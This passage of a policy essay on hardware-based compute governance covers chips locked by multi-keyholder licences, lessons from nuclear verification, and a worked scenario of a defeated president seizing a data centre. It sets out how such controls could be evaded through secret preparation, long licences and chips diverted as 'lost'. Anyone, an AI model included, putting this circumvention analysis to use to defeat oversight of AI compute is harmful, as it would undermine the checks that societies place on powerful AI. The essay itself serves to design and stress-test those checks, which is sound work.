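Petrie and colleagues suggest, as a partial answer, that developers could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. A seizer would then have to overcome these controls to copy the model to other machines or remove the safeguards. This could help a lot if the safeguards blocked the tasks a coup needs, such as mass surveillance. Otherwise, the model would remain useful to the seizer until the licence expired.

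Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always run certain workloads once the keyholders had approved them, to protect users from keyholders who abuse their power. This would stop a foreign government from switching off a hospital's AI system, but it could also let someone who seized the chips keep running a model forever. Designers would have to choose between protecting users from keyholders and limiting what can be done with seized chips, or keep the most capable models off the list of permanently approved workloads.

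Using an existing model also takes fewer chips than training a new one. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking rules on training would require compromising many chips, while breaking rules on how people use a model would require only a few. Even one failure might let a copy of the model leak, and the keyholders could not recall it. Multi-keyholder control is therefore much better suited to delaying new models than to recalling existing ones.

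#### Delay for the wrong side

Hardware rules could also slow the states responding to a violation. If one state secretly found a way around the controls, it could refuse to sign new rules and leave every other state bound by the old ones. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, because each state could resume its own work as soon as it caught another cheating. They make an exception for cases in which a short violation could be decisive before anyone could respond.

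This is a good argument against relying on hardware locks between two equal rivals. It is weaker in a domestic seizure, because the control already keeps the seizer's chips locked, and the other institutions need that rather than a competing model of their own.

An article in War on the Rocks defends agreements that provide only notice of a rival's progress. It acknowledges that "warning is a weaker bargain than a capability cap", but argues that warning can still reduce the harm from surprise and suits rivals who are unsure that a temporary lead would last. The article also notes that each improvement in monitoring may reveal strategically valuable information, so states may refuse the monitoring that would make the delay useful.

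### Tests from the nuclear record

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found plausible similarities between verification in nuclear arms control and in AI treaties. In both, inspectors must track dual-use items across a whole country, protect secrets, and catch cheats who have ample resources. Baker thought that states would probably accept less costly verification for AI, because they gave AI security a low priority at the time.

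The tests below are an inference from the Iranian and North Korean cases. Nobody has yet tried them on a working AI control.

| Test | Nuclear evidence | What a compute control would need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the violation visible? | Inspectors could see changes at declared plants, but others usually found the secret ones | Monitoring of declared chips, and a way to notice missing ones |
| Who acts, with what means, and how fast? | Governments took years to decide, then acted within weeks | Responders who do not depend on the seizer |
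| Is the delay longer than detection time plus action time? | A year left time for sanctions before force, and a week did not | Estimates of all three times |
| Does it survive small violations? | Iran exceeded its limits a little at a time | Small penalties that keyholders would really use |
| Is it recalculated as technology changes? | Better centrifuges shortened what the 2015 limits could achieve | Regular reviews, and power to tighten the rules |

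Authorities would probably notice large violations. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), if most AI chips reported their locations, a large number of chips ceasing to report would alert the authorities. Chip registries will become less useful, according to the same paper, as developers learn to combine new, registered chips with older, unregistered ones.

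Small losses are harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government diverts some chips and claims to have lost them. This is close to creep-out, because no single loss would justify ending an agreement. They propose refusing licences for the missing chips. This is the sort of partial penalty that snapback lacked, and a government that had really lost the chips would have no reason to object.

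Recalculation may require new hardware as well as new estimates. Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into a chip becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the chip. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI progress for a while but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers pass today's frontier without large data centres.

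### A hypothetical seizure

Suppose a president who has lost an election sends troops to a national data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalent chips. Any new training run or licence extension needs signatures from four of five keyholders: the president's office, a committee of the legislature, a regulator appointed by the courts, an allied government and an international agency. Licences last 90 days and are staggered so that about the same number of chips lose their licence each day.

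The president wants to train a new model with 10^26 operations, which takes 29 days at the chip speeds used earlier. The other times are assumptions chosen to show how the tests work:

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Others notice an open seizure | 1 day |
| Others notice if officials conceal it as maintenance | 60 days |
| Courts and legislature get the power cut off | 30 days |
| Allied sanctions and supply cuts force the president to stop | 90 days |
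| The president's engineers overcome the controls, starting from nothing | 180 days |
| They overcome the controls after secret preparation | 14 days |

The allied figure is optimistic. The snapback timetable allowed 65 days for the legal steps alone, and sanctions did not change Iran's policy within months.

The next table shows the time the president needs to produce the new model minus detection time and action time, assuming that courts and allies each start work as soon as they learn of the seizure.

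| Situation | New model ready | Time left after domestic action | Time left after allied action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open seizure, no preparation | 209 days | 178 days | 118 days |
| Concealed seizure, no preparation | 209 days | 119 days | 59 days |
| Open seizure, secret preparation | 43 days | 12 days | None: 48 days late |
| Concealed seizure, secret preparation | 43 days | None: 47 days late | None: 107 days late |

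If engineers have not prepared before the seizure, the design leaves ample time to respond, even if the seizure stays secret for two months. If they have prepared, the response comes too late in three of the four cases, and only domestic action against an open seizure comes in time, with 12 days to spare. Albright described the same danger in Iran, which might finish most of a bomb before touching its inspected uranium. An estimate that counts from the seizure is therefore too long if engineers can do most of the work beforehand. Designers should test the controls against a team that has already prepared, and keyholders should watch for signs of preparation as well as for the seizure itself.

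The column for domestic action also assumes that somebody obeys the court. If the president controls the electricity company and the staff stay at their posts, only the allies can respond, and they are too late in both cases with preparation. Placing some of the means of response beyond the president's reach would help. The three keyholders outside the country's executive and legislature would not be enough if one of them is a regulator whom the president can arrest, because the president could then get three signatures by also coercing the committee. If a new licence required four signatures, the allied government and the international agency could still block it together by not signing, without having to send soldiers or even reach a decision.

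Existing models fail the test because the president can use any approved model on the first day, and half of the chips still have valid licences on day 45. If domestic action came after 31 days, the president would have had a month to use such a model for propaganda, surveillance or planning, as far as its safeguards allowed.

Shorter licences would reduce this period and provide a second barrier if the rule on fresh signatures failed. With 90-day licences whose expiry dates are evenly spread, the seized chips would pass 10^26 operations in about 36 days and could do about 1.6 × 10^26 before the last one stopped. If licences lasted less than 58 days, the chips would all stop before the run was complete. But shorter licences would also give every keyholder more frequent chances to demand concessions by threatening not to sign, so the designers would have to weigh that risk against the added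 protection.

Suppose the government had committed small violations before the seizure, reporting 500 chips a month as lost for a year. It would have 6,000 chips outside the data centre, and no single report would have looked like a coup. If the keyholders had refused to renew the licences for these chips, all but the most recently lost would have stopped working by the day of the seizure. If they had renewed the licences to avoid a quarrel, the president would have working chips that no inspector could find. The control works only if keyholders routinely withhold licences from missing chips, starting with the first batch.

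The times would also need regular revision. If algorithms improve at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, after two years the 29-day training run would take about three days. Without preparation, the president would still need 183 days, because the controls account for 180 of them. With preparation, the total would fall from 43 days to 17, and the courts would be two weeks too late. The longest licence that could expire in time to interrupt the run would fall from 58 days to about six. AI that is better at finding security flaws could also shorten the 180 days, so keyholders would need to repeat their tests with the best systems available and be able to shorten licences without the seizer's consent.
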